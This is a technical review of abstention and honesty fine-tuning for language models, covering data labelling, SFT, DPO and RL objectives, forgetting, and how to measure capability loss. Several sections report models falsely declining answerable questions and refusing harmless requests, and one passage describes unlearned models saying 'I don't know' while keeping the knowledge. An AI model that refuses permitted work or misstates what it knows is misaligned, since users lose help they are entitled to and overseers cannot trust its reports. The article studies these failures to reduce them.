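# Preserving general capabilities during abstention and honesty fine-tuning

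## What abstention fine-tuning is and what it can damage

Abstention fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to answer the questions it can answer reliably and decline the rest, for example by saying "I don't know" or naming the missing information. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. This procedure can produce a fluent answer even when the model has no basis for one, and researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations. Abstention fine-tuning is one kind of honesty fine-tuning, which also includes training a model to state its confidence truthfully and to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

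The training adjusts the weights of an existing model, called the starting model. The model also uses these weights to do arithmetic, write code and prose, and follow instructions. Abilities like these, which the training does not aim to change, are its general capabilities, and a decline in them is capability loss. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, reports an experiment in which models refused too much and forgot general capabilities after all their weights were fine-tuned for abstention. The size of such losses varies considerably between experiments.

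### Building the training data

Developers cannot look inside a model and read off which facts it has stored. They ask it instead, and treat reliable correct answers as knowledge. The usual procedure, which Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, and Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, both followed, has four steps:

1. Take a set of questions with recorded answers, such as the trivia collection TriviaQA.
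2. Put each question to the starting model several times, usually ten, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ.
3. Compute the share of answers that are correct. Yang and colleagues call this share the expected accuracy.
4. Compare the share with a threshold. At or above it, the training target is one of the model's own correct answers. Below it, the target becomes "I don't know".

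Suppose a model is sampled ten times on when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers 1859 four times, 1869 three times, 1867 twice and 1882 once. The right answer is 1869, so the expected accuracy is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the question becomes an unanswerable example with "I don't know" as its target. A question the model gets right nine times out of ten stays in the set as an answerable example.

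Researchers have chosen very different thresholds. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 in their main experiments, which would keep 1869 as the target for the canal question, while Cheng and colleagues used 1.0, which requires all ten sampled answers to be correct. A higher threshold puts more abstentions into the training data, so the model abstains more often.

The labels are also specific to one model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels derived from Mistral's answers rather than its own, the share of test questions it either answered correctly or rightly declined fell from 74.8% to 69.0%, partly because the Mistral labels contained more abstentions.

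Even labels based on a model's own answers contain errors. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that lucky guesses make unknown facts look known, and badly formatted answers make known facts look unknown. They use a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to find questions near the boundary between known and unknown facts, and discard them.

Other methods don't need recorded answers. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, sample ten answers to each question, group them by meaning, and measure how widely they scatter. The measure is the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. For the canal question the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 1.28, whereas ten answers in agreement give 0. Questions with entropy above a chosen threshold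 get abstention as their target. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use only one answer per question. They average the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, and set the target to abstention for the questions with the lowest averages. On each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found no detectable difference in hallucination rates between this method and training with correctness labels. Both methods fail when a model is consistently and confidently wrong, because its wrong answer then goes into the training set as a target.

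So far, "unanswerable" has meant that this particular model does not know the answer, though a larger model might. A second kind of unanswerable question is one that no one can answer, because it lacks a premise, rests on a false one, or concerns something that no one has found out. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not state the dog's weight. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) includes a problem that asks for x² + y, given that x is positive and cos(arctan x) = x. The equation determines x, but nothing defines y.

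For this second kind, the label depends on the question alone, so developers don't need to sample a model's answers and can use the same data for any model. They can also generate the data. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used the model o3-mini to rewrite competition problems so that they could no longer be solved. In a problem about subsets of the numbers 1 to 2015, for example, the rewrite replaced those numbers with "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged 87% of them sound, so a fair number of the questions are mislabelled. The two kinds also teach different skills. To abstain on an obscure date, a model needs some internal signal of uncertainty, whereas to abstain on the dog's dose it needs to detect what the question leaves out.

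### Training on the data

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use such a data set. The model learns to reproduce each question's target token by token. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the t-th token of the target and the sum runs over all tokens of all targets. The loss is small when the model gives each target token a high probability. It is computed the same way for "I don't know" as for any other target, with no separate penalty for declining a question that the model could have answered.

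Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used version, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Cheng and colleagues built the pairs from their abstention data. For known questions, the correct answer was chosen over "I don't know", and for unknown questions, "I don't know" was chosen over the model's wrong answer. The pairs for known questions explicitly train the model against needless abstention. In their tests, the supervised model answered 28.6% of all TriviaQA questions correctly and the DPO model 39.3%, but the DPO model also declined fewer of the questions it should have declined.

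In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of learning from a fixed target text. A rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the model learns about abstention therefore depends on how responses are scored. Shi and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else, so declining a solvable problem scored the same as getting it wrong. Liang and colleagues scored abstaining on an answerable question below answering it wrongly. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable questions, an abstention scored 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly named the missing information. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one question and rates each against the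 group's average. If the model abstains on a solvable problem in one sample and solves it in another, training therefore makes the correct solution more likely.

Training against sycophancy uses the same tools as abstention fine-tuning and also starts by testing what the model knows. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labelled examples into claims, such as "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added a fictional user who agrees or disagrees with each claim, and set the target response to the truth regardless of the user's opinion. Before training, they tested the model on each claim without the user's opinion and discarded those it got wrong, whereas abstention data would have kept those claims and relabelled them. They discarded them because a model that cannot tell whether a claim is true cannot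 learn that its truth is independent of the user's opinion, and may learn to agree or disagree at random. The targets also differ, since training against sycophancy teaches a model to keep its answer, while abstention training teaches it to withhold one.

Training a model to keep correct answers under pressure can make it less likely to correct wrong ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers. On a fact-checking data set, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after seeing supporting evidence fell by 53.7 points. This trade-off was common in their results, but on a set of questions about little-known entities the same training improved both rates.

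### Why other abilities change

A neural network's skills share weights, so training on new material can severely damage what the network learned before. Researchers have described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism in a very small model, where a layer with weights W turns an input k into an internal state h = Wk. When gradient descent changes W to reduce the error on a new input k_b, it also shifts the state of an old input k_a by an amount proportional to their overlap, k_b · k_a. The old state doesn't change if the overlap is zero, but if the inputs are similar, it moves in the direction that reduces the error on k_b.

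The same pattern appears in full-sized language models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts. The models began to get real facts wrong when the invented entities had names that looked real, but they forgot almost nothing when the entities had random identifiers, even after a million new facts. The forgetting seems to come mainly from interference between similar representations rather than a shortage of storage.

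A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still hold the relevant knowledge. In one experiment, Palit and colleagues trained a model only on new facts. Its recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly eroded. The collapse came from a shift common to all the internal states, which hid the old facts without erasing them. One condition for the collapse was that the new answers lay close together in the model's output vocabulary. Abstention data may well meet this condition, since a large share of their targets can be the same sentence, but the experiment did not include such data. Abstention data look comparatively safe in another respect, because their targets for answerable questions are usually answers the model already gives. Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on known facts left accuracy on other known facts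 stable.

Damage can be uneven. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an intervention that zeroed a small number of weights chosen for their role in sycophancy. Reading comprehension, factual recall and code generation stayed close to their original levels, but the model became less responsive to credible sources, which general benchmarks alone would not have shown.

To say how far a model has moved, researchers compare its predictions before and after training, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

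KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)).

Suppose a question has only two possible first tokens, "Paris" or the "I" of "I don't know". The starting model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives 0.5 and 0.5. With the starting model as P, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. If fine-tuning had left the probabilities unchanged, the divergence would be 0. The order of the models matters, since the divergence is 0.511 with the fine-tuned model as P. The reinforcement learning objective in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses this second order, while Kaplan and colleagues use the first, with a lightly trained earlier copy of the model as P. In practice, researchers average the divergence over many tokens and prompts. It reflects any change in the model's probabilities, including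 the new abstentions that the training was meant to produce.

### Capability loss and false abstention

A fine-tuned model may score lower because it has lost a capability or because it abstains on questions it should have answered, which is called false abstention. An and Xu separate these two causes by sorting questions according to whether the model answered them correctly before fine-tuning.

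| Starting model's answer | Fine-tuned model correct | Fine-tuned model wrong | Fine-tuned model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ability kept | Ability lost or hidden | False abstention |
| Wrong | Improvement | Error remains | Correct abstention |

Plain accuracy lumps together the second and third cells of the upper row. For example, in *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer using retrieved documents, a 3-billion-parameter model tuned to abstain with Trust-Align scored 22.7% on answerable questions, against 49.1% for its starting model. Most of this drop was abstention. The tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted was 52.2%, against 50.3% for the starting model. Some real loss is still possible, because the tuned model chose which questions to attempt. If it had skipped mainly the hard ones, its accuracy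 on the rest should have risen by more than two points.

The table covers only the kind of questions used in training. Checking whether the model still writes working code or follows complicated instructions requires separate tests, and a model can pass those tests while abstaining far too often on trivia.

### Techniques for limiting the damage

Mixing adds ordinary instruction data, unrelated to abstention, to the fine-tuning set. Replay reuses data from earlier training stages, or a substitute for it, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. Changing the ratio of answerable to unanswerable examples changes how often abstention is the right response in training, so it affects false abstention most directly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix product, the adapter. A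 narrower method, which *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) calls supervised pinpoint tuning, trains only the few components that most affect sycophancy. A KL penalty adds a term to the training objective that penalizes predictions for diverging from the starting model's. On-policy training uses outputs the model has just produced, which tend to require smaller changes than text from other sources. Self-distillation uses an earlier copy of the same model as the teacher. Small learning rates shrink each weight update, and stopping early reduces the number of updates. Weight averaging blends the fine-tuned weights with those of the starting model after training.

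## How capability loss is measured and how large it has been

Researchers measure capability loss by giving the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same tests and comparing their scores. Published results range from almost no change to the loss of more than half the correct answers. They vary partly because researchers ran the tests differently and counted different things as failures.

### A sound before-and-after test

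Tests for capability loss should cover tasks far from the training data, such as arithmetic, coding and following instructions. Four benchmarks are common in this literature. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school math word problems. HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, and the model's code must pass test cases. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A single benchmark can fail to show the damage. In one experiment on sycophancy, GSM8K accuracy fell by 8.57 points while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.05.

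Declined questions need a separate count from wrong answers, because plain accuracy cannot distinguish false abstention from lost ability.

Prompts should stay the same before and after training, because a new prompt can change behaviour as much as training does. *DeclineCraft* reports tests of Abstain-R1, which Zhai, Liang and Kang trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The starting model correctly declined 35.7% of unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt, and Abstain-R1 declined 87.7% with the prompt template from its own training. With that same template, the starting model declined 75.7%, so the template alone accounts for 40 of the 52 points between the first two results.

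A good test also compares the fine-tuned model with a control, a second copy of the starting model fine-tuned on the same questions but with ordinary answers in place of "I don't know". Any fine-tuning can cause forgetting, so researchers need this comparison, as well as one with the starting model, to tell whether the abstention targets caused the loss.

Finally, the scores need error bars. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.61 points, and a change of 2.44 points is four problems. Suppose a fine-tuned model fails ten problems that the starting model solved and solves six that the starting model failed. If fine-tuning had no real effect, each of those 16 problems would be equally likely to change in either direction, and an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 45% of the time. Even with four losses and no gains, that probability would be 12.5%, so a four-problem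 fall is never statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whatever the mix of gains and losses. The smallest fall that can be significant is six problems, or 3.66 points, and only if the model gains none.

The same drop in score is stronger evidence of a real loss on a larger test. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on HumanEval (one problem), 1.5 on a 200-problem sample of GSM8K (three problems) and 2.6 on 9,183 MMLU questions (about 240 questions). The paper describes all three drops as minimal. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), so the standard error of the MMLU difference is about 0.6 points even if we treat the two runs as independent. The MMLU loss is small but almost certainly real, and the other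 two could easily be chance.

Tests with a few hundred questions can miss a capability loss of several points. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports twelve comparisons on 500 questions each, with 95% intervals ranging from ±3.5 to ±6.2 points. Every interval includes zero and is narrow enough to rule out a collapse, but not a loss of three points. Comparing the two models question by question gives narrower intervals because it removes the variation in question difficulty that affects both models.

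Testing many methods on many benchmarks creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. *InstructReplay* (2026) makes 36 pairwise comparisons among eight training methods and the starting model. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two "significant" differences, so the researchers divided the threshold by 36. Their intervals, like the others above, account only for variation from the choice of questions. Changing the random seed used in training also changes the resulting model somewhat, and a single run cannot show by how much. An and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds.

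### Small losses in "Alignment for Honesty"

The best-known early result, from Yang and colleagues in 2023, is reassuring. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-Chat, using the 13-billion-parameter version in their main experiments, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions split evenly between ones the model had answered correctly and ones it had not. Two of their variants did especially well. Confidence-Verb puts a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" before the answers to known questions. Multisample turns each of ten sampled answers to a question into a training example and replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", so a question the model gets right seven times out of ten contributes seven answers and three abstentions.

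| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | Accuracy on easy known questions | MMLU accuracy | Helpfulness (GPT-4, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.71% | 100% | 47.17% | 8.62 |
| Confidence-Verb | 73.34% | 96.8% | 49.89% | 8.61 |
| Multisample | 68.88% | 96.2% | 49.90% | 8.56 |
| Control without abstention | 71.47% | 87.7% | 49.28% | not rated |

The helpfulness ratings come closest to a test of general capabilities. They cover 1,320 requests for things like summaries, code, emails and creative writing, and on average they barely changed. Code may be an exception. GPT-4's rating for code fell from 6.11 to 5.70 with Confidence-Verb and 5.69 with Multisample. The rating from a second judge, a 13-billion-parameter model called Auto-J, barely changed, going from 4.59 to 4.52 and 4.61 respectively. It is hard to say which judge was right, because code made up only about 120 of the requests,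 the ratings have no error bars, and neither judge ran the code.

Yang and colleagues trained the control model on the same 8,000 questions, but used TriviaQA's recorded answers as targets for the unknown ones. On a test of 1,000 easy questions that the starting model had generated and answered correctly, the control lost 12.3 points, compared with 3.2 for Confidence-Verb and 3.8 for Multisample. Teaching the model to give answers it did not know apparently did more harm than teaching it to decline. Yang and colleagues suggest that such targets train a model to make things up, and estimate that about a quarter of the control's questions had answers it was very unlikely to know.

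The small losses of the two abstaining models may not come from training. The researchers selected the easy questions because the starting model got them right, so its score on them is 100% by construction and any change in behaviour can only lower it. The fine-tuned models were also given an instruction that they could decline to answer, but the starting model was not. With that instruction, the starting model scored 96.8%, the same as Confidence-Verb.

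The prompt mattered even more on TriviaQA. The starting model scored 73.71% with a bare question-and-answer prompt, but the instruction that permitted abstention lowered this to 64.70%. With the same prompt, both variants answered more questions correctly than the starting model. The instruction made the starting model decline many questions it could answer, and training seems to have made it more selective about declining, so the higher scores should not be read as new knowledge.

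MMLU accuracy went up slightly, but the test was insensitive to abstention because models rarely declined when they could pick one of four options. Adding just 284 MMLU questions to the training set lowered Multisample's MMLU accuracy to 33.73%, 13.4 points below the starting model's 47.17%. Multisample then declined 44.6% of the MMLU questions that the starting model had answered correctly. Those questions amount to 21 points of accuracy, so false abstention was enough to explain the whole drop. Confidence-Verb stayed at 48.82% with the same additions. Accuracy on a benchmark can therefore hold up because its format differs from the training data, then fall once a few hundred training examples share that format.

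Other starting models gave less uniform results. With Confidence-Verb, TriviaQA accuracy rose from 44.43% to 49.60% for Qwen-Chat-7B and fell from 58.86% to 51.24% for Baichuan2-Chat-7B. Llama-2-Chat-7B and Llama-2-Chat-70B each lost between 1 and 1.5 points.

### Large falls in DeclineCraft

*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports far larger falls. Its 700 answerable questions are about the game Minecraft, and each model receives five retrieved passages with every question. Trust-Align, a form of preference optimisation, lowered answer accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7% in the 3-billion-parameter model described earlier and from 57.9% to 24.5% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Both models became much better at declining unanswerable questions, declining close to 90% of them, but they also declined more than half of the answerable ones.

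The accuracy lost to this false abstention can be calculated from the starting models' scores on the questions that the tuned models declined. The smaller tuned model declined 395 questions on which its starting model had scored 43.2%, which removed 395/700 × 43.2 = 24.4 points from overall accuracy, out of a total fall of 26.4. The larger one declined 401 questions on which its starting model had scored 52.4%, which removed 30.0 points out of 33.4. False abstention thus accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall in both cases.

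The rest comes from questions that the tuned models attempted. The smaller model attempted an easier selection of questions, so its accuracy on them looked slightly better than its starting model's. A fairer comparison scores both models on the 305 questions that the tuned model attempted. From the published figures, the starting model's score on these works out at 56.7%, and the tuned model's was 52.2%, a loss of 4.5 points. For the larger model, the same calculation gives 65.3% before tuning and 57.4% after, a loss of 7.9 points.

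These differences look like a real loss of accuracy, but the evidence is weak. With about 300 questions, a 95% interval for the difference extends roughly 8 points either way if the two scores are treated as independent. A paired comparison would be more precise, but *DeclineCraft* does not include one.

The training also doesn't match the test, because Trust-Align teaches a model to decline whenever the retrieved passages lack the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. This mismatch can justify only some of the refusals, because the retriever found the passage the question was based on for 91% of the answerable questions. Abstain-R1, which was tested with its own prompt template, scored 44.9%, only 4.2 points below its starting model.

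The two sets of experiments used different models, objectives and test questions, so they don't show that abstention training became more harmful between 2023 and 2026. Yang and colleagues also used a low learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

### Tests beyond question answering

Neither set of experiments tests whether models can still do mathematics or write working code, and most recent work on abstention doesn't either. Of six papers from 2025 and 2026 that trained language models to abstain, four measured only question answering: An and Xu, An and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and *TIAR* (2026). *TIAR* treats accuracy on AbstentionBench as an indicator of general capability, but this is the same benchmark it uses to measure abstention. A model could do well on such a test even if training had made it worse at programming.

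Abstention training can lower accuracy even on a task that differs only modestly from the training task. An and colleagues trained models to decline trivia questions when answering from memory, then gave them passages that contained the answers. With one version of their method, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 51.5%, wrong answers fell from 28.8% to 9.2%, and the model declined the remaining 39.3% of questions. On net, about half of those abstentions replaced wrong answers and half replaced correct ones.

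The other two papers report general benchmarks. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, updating all the weights. They then used safety data to train the same models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that only look harmful. The table gives each score before abstention training, after it, and after the safety training.

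| Model | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9 → 65.5 → 61.8% | 65.5 → 42.3 → 66.6% | 26.4 → 59.6 → 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 → 70.8 → 70.5% | 62.6 → 37.5 → 70.1% | 35.3 → 54.8 → 18.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.2 → 65.2 → 69.6% | 47.6 → 45.2 → 51.8% | 82.8 → 68.6 → 32.4% |

Abstention training lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 23 points and Qwen's by 25, far too much to be chance. MMLU accuracy rose in both models, so a study that used only MMLU would have reported an improvement. Gemma's score fell clearly on MMLU but only slightly on GSM8K. The experiment had no control trained on the same questions with ordinary answers, so fine-tuning in general may have caused part of the falls.

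*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, and 3,468 ordinary prompts with answers. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, removes from each answer any claims the model cannot consistently recall, and substitutes a refusal if too little is left. A control model learned from the original answers to the same prompts.

| Benchmark | Control | Recall Rewrite |
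|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 83.6% | 81.3% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 57.5% | 54.3% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 54.4% | 55.5% |

The average was 0.9 points lower than the control's, so training with some refusals can lower the average only slightly compared with ordinary training on the same prompts. This doesn't show how much either kind of training would damage a model that has already learned to follow instructions, which is the usual starting point for abstention fine-tuning.

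Related work on images also found no general loss. *FINER* (2026) describes training vision-language models to reject false details in questions about an image. The researchers worried that this would make the models reject too much, so they tested them on six general benchmarks. LLaVA-1.6-7B's average score rose from 48.4 to 50.3. However, these models learned to correct false descriptions rather than withhold answers.

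### Three sources of a lower score

A drop like the one on GSM8K can happen because the model declines ordinary problems, answers in a different format or at a different length, or has lost some of the skill. Each cause shows up differently in the responses.

Abstention that spreads to ordinary prompts is the easiest form of capability loss to detect, because researchers can count the refusals. Becker and colleagues did this for the two largest falls in their results. On IFEval, Recall Rewrite refused 30 of the 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. The two models scored almost the same on the remaining prompts (56.3% and 56.5%), so the refusals accounted for the whole 3.2-point difference. On GSM8K, there were no refusals, and the errors were ordinary reasoning mistakes. The researchers attribute that fall to variation between training runs, since other methods differed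 from the control by similar or larger amounts.

Son and colleagues did not count refusals on GSM8K separately, but their other results suggest that abstention had spread. Llama and Qwen refused many more harmless requests after abstention training and lost over 20 points on GSM8K, while Gemma refused fewer and lost about two. Three models are too few to establish the connection, and reading the GSM8K responses would be a much more direct test.

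A change in format can cause a scoring program to mark a correct answer wrong. Many programs look for the answer in a fixed place, so a model that has learned to write "The total is 18 apples" may fail a test that expects a bare number after a marker. Researchers can check by scoring the same responses twice, once with a strict rule and once with a tolerant one. If the strict score falls and the tolerant one does not, the model can still do the arithmetic. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses a tolerant rule for GSM8K that accepts the correct final number even if the rest of the answer breaks the expected format.

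Long answers can run into the output limit before they reach the result. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* dropped MMLU from one comparison because a short limit cut off models that began with an explanation. Son and colleagues capped output at 256 tokens, which may have cut off some worked solutions on GSM8K. Raising the limit and counting unfinished answers would show how many solutions were cut off.

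Fine-tuning can also make answers too short. Abstention data often pair a question with a name or a single sentence, and a model trained on them may stop writing out its working. *InstructReplay* found a large effect after another kind of narrow training. Standard fine-tuning on new facts cut the median response length by at least half on tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and general scores fell by an average of 28 points. Shorter working can produce wrong answers, which a more tolerant scoring rule won't recover. A useful check is to test the original and fine-tuned models with the unchanged prompts and again with prompts that ask for step-by-step working. If the second test closes the gap between their scores, the fine-tuned model had mostly stopped writing out its working rather than lost the ability to solve the problems.

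A model has lost skill if, on problems it attempts and finishes answering, it is wrong more often than before. Researchers have to compare the two models on the same problems, for the reason *DeclineCraft* illustrates. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) runs into this difficulty with safety training. Across 26 models, the average score on answered questions about sensitive cultural topics rose from about 0.48 before instruction training to 0.66 at its last stage, even as refusals increased. The paper concludes that training suppresses answers without erasing knowledge. That may well be right, but some of the rise could come from which questions the later models answered.

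Follow-up questions can show whether a model still has knowledge that it refuses to give. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) examines models trained to forget selected topics. Those trained to say "I don't know" refused often but still held much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, which a simple follow-up question could elicit. The same test would work for false abstention, because a model that declines a question and then answers it correctly when pressed has not lost the fact.

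A skill that returns quickly with further training was probably never lost. After the safety training, Llama's GSM8K accuracy was slightly above its original level and Qwen's was more than seven points above it. Son and colleagues chose the safety data to teach the models when to refuse, not to teach mathematics, so the recovery suggests that most of the 23- and 25-point falls came from abstention or a change in how the models wrote their answers.

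## Mixing in ordinary instruction data and replaying earlier training data

In Son and colleagues' experiment, mathematics scores recovered after the models trained on data that included ordinary answers to harmless requests. Developers can also include ordinary answers from the start, through either mixing or replay. Mixing can use any ordinary instruction data, whereas replay needs data the starting model has already trained on. Developers who release a model's weights rarely release its training data, so replay usually needs a substitute, either a similar public collection or text generated by the starting model.

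In practice, mixing in ordinary instruction data and replaying earlier training data overlap. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) used two public instruction sets, OpenHermes and UltraChat, as a substitute for the private instruction data behind Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A developer who only wanted to mix in ordinary data could have picked the same sets.

### The procedure

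Both methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose the auxiliary data, meaning the ordinary or replayed examples.
2. Set their share of each batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each weight update.
3. Compute the loss on the abstention data and on the auxiliary data, and update the weights to reduce the weighted sum:

L_total = L_abstention + λ L_auxiliary

Each L is the average of −log p over the target tokens in its own data, and λ sets how much the auxiliary data count. With λ = 0, the loss is that of plain abstention fine-tuning. *Forgetting in Language Models* uses the same formula for fine-tuning in general. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) treats the second term as a regulariser, a term that restrains training. When λ is above 0, a weight change that helps with abstention but makes the model worse at predicting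 the auxiliary text raises the second term.

A simpler version shuffles both kinds of example into one batch and averages the loss over all target tokens. If a fraction s of those tokens are auxiliary, the average is (1 − s) L_abstention + s L_auxiliary. Dividing by 1 − s gives the weighted sum again, with λ = s/(1 − s). An auxiliary share of one half therefore gives λ = 1, and a share of one sixth gives λ = 0.2.

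This s is based on token counts, whereas published ratios are often based on example counts. Suppose a training set has five 10-token abstentions for every 300-token ordinary answer. The ordinary data are one sixth of the examples but 86% of the target tokens (300 of every 350). Code that averages the loss within each example before averaging across examples would bring their weight back to one sixth, so the same 5:1 ratio can give very different amounts of protection.

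The extra data also requires more compute. Kotha and Liang note that if the amount of new data stays fixed, using a fraction ρ of training steps for replay multiplies the total number of steps by 1/(1 − ρ). A share of one sixth adds 20% more steps, and a share of one half doubles them. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a method that uses less compute, which calculates the replay loss on a batch a quarter the size of the main one and weights that loss by λ.

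### Mixing in training against sycophancy

In 2022, the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, found that this training lowered scores on several language benchmarks. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. Wei and colleagues cited that result in 2023 when they checked whether their training against sycophancy caused similar losses.

"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" trained four Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps. The training set had five synthetic anti-sycophancy examples for every ordinary instruction example. The ordinary examples came from the collection used to turn PaLM into Flan-PaLM, so mixing them in also replayed earlier training data. After training, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points less often on questions without a correct answer.

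Wei and colleagues then tested the models on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. As a control, they trained the same starting models for another 1,000 steps on ordinary instruction data alone.

| Test | Change after training against sycophancy | Largest fall in the control |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | −1.6 to +0.6 points | 3.6 points |
| The same benchmarks, step-by-step answers | −1.5 to +3.1 points | 4.7 points |
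| MMLU, no worked examples in the prompt | −1.2 to +0.1 points | 1.6 points |

Scores fell further in the control than after the training against sycophancy, so Wei and colleagues concluded that the small changes did not reflect a real difference in ability. That seems right, but they report no benchmark scores for a model trained on the synthetic examples alone, so the results don't show how much of this stability came from mixing. Training on such narrow data for a thousand steps might have done little harm even without mixing.

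Wei and colleagues did vary the ratio of synthetic to ordinary data in the three smaller models, but measured only sycophancy. One test used absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that a user claimed to agree with. A training set with only 16% synthetic examples changed the larger models' behaviour considerably. Higher proportions made little further difference until no ordinary data remained, and they concluded that keeping a small amount of it was crucial.

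On questions of opinion, the models almost always became less sycophantic as the synthetic share rose. The largest improvements came as it rose from 66% to 83% and from 83% to 100%. Ordinary data therefore limited the improvement on this test, although a little of it was necessary on the other. The 5:1 ratio, or 83% synthetic data, was a compromise between the two tests.

### Replay during LoRA fine-tuning

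Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) ran a much harsher test in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on five narrow tasks, each with only 1,000 training examples: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. They trained LoRA adapters smaller than 0.5% of the model and averaged every result over seven random seeds. To measure capability loss, they averaged scores on six benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval, IFEval, TruthfulQA, and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

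Plain LoRA fine-tuning did severe damage, and the larger models lost more.

| Model size | General score before | Points lost | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 38.8 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 44.0 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 49.1 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 47.4 |

After training on 1,000 examples of a narrow task, the 14-billion-parameter model scored below the original 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger models started with higher scores and lost a larger proportion of them, 31% at 14 billion parameters against 19% at 1.5 billion. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites 2023 experiments in which forgetting also increased with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and it describes replay as the most widely adopted defence. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that forgetting decreased with size, but the researchers trained far smaller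 models from scratch and compared them at equal pretraining loss.

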